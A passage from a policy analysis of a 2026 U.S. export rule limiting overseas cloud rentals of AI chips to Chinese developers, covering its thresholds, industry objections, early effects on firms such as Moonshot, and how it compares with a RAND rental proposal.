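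Huang is also right that the government had deliberately left cloud access open, and the rule takes some account of advice from Heim and Egan, and from CSET, to keep it open. The rule allows small rentals and lets BIS approve large ones, so it is not a general ban. It also covers both foreign and American providers, which weakens the objection that customers will simply switch from Amazon to a Malaysian competitor. Because it does not cover data centers in the United States, any demand it displaces may move there, where American authorities can most easily see it.

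The new threshold is about a sixtieth of the 48,000 H100s that Heim and Egan had in mind when they advised identity checks. The lower figure is easier to defend in 2026 than it would have been in 2023, because a company can now do a lot with a few thousand chips and China rents much more compute. But it will also catch some universities and ordinary businesses, and licensing officers will have to spend time on each application.

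The threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites are among the main points for industry to contest, and Morrison Foerster recommends commenting on both. Operators also dislike the suggestion that some of their earlier deals may have been unlawful. Their complaint is reasonable, because a provider that followed BIS's published opinions could not have anticipated a 2026 rule.

The rule may be difficult to apply because the officials who now have to interpret it did not write it. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council did. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Early written guidance on terms such as "linked" and "recommender" is therefore more important than usual.

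### Early effects on Chinese developers

The rule changed at least one company's plans within days. Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At about $80,000 per chip, the price implied by Tencent's contracts, the deal would have covered nearly 1,900 Blackwells, about six times the threshold.

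Moonshot was already looking for other suppliers before the rule. Hess reported on 6 November that it was seeking access to Nvidia chips through European "neoclouds", newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The rule also blocks any large rental from these companies, because section 744.24 applies in Europe as it does in Indonesia. A rule that covered only Southeast Asia would probably have moved the deal elsewhere instead of stopping it.

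The wider effect is harder to measure. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. That total may overstate the loss to Chinese developers, because a provider waiting for a licence may still start the service in March, and some developers could replace the computing power from cancelled deals elsewhere.

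SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more of their models inside China and run them in overseas data centers. That would be an odd result, because BIS worries most about training. It would also increase demand for chips inside China, including smuggled ones.

Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft's estimate, told Rogelberg that smugglers would probably turn to Japan, Taiwan and Europe as licences made Southeast Asia harder to use. If developers who lose their rentals start buying from those smugglers, nobody will be able to cut off their access to chips the way a provider can cut off a rental. That risk is a reason to strengthen inspections in the new transit countries while restricting rentals, but not a strong reason to leave rentals open, because smuggled chips are scarce and expensive and can't easily replace a million rented ones.

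In a report published after the rule, SemiAnalysis forecast that the largest Chinese cloud companies would double their leasing of overseas data centers between 2026 and 2029. This could happen despite the rule if BIS grants many licences, if recommender systems account for much of the growth, or if providers find ways to stay just below the threshold.

### Renting instead of selling under the new rule

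RAND wanted renting to replace sales, but American policy now restricts renting while allowing some sales. An approved Chinese customer that could reportedly buy up to 75,000 H200s in May 2026 can rent only about 757 in Johor before the provider needs a licence. BIS may approve either transaction, but the reported sales limit is about a hundred times the limit for renting without a licence, even though a provider can end a rental and a sale leaves the chips in China for good.

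The rules for Blackwells are closer to what RAND wanted. BIS presumes it will refuse licences to sell them to China, but it considers large rentals abroad case by case. It could therefore let a Chinese company rent chips that it would not let the company buy. It could also attach conditions to the licence, such as a short contract, regular reports on use and an obligation to cut off access when told to.

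How much the rule conflicts with the proposal will depend on how BIS handles the applications. If it approves well-run providers and refuses the rest, section 744.24 could provide the supervision that rentals abroad have lacked. If it refuses nearly all of them, large rentals will be available mainly in the United States. A developer such as Moonshot would then have to choose between an American data center, where the authorities can demand its records, and whatever chips it can get in China.
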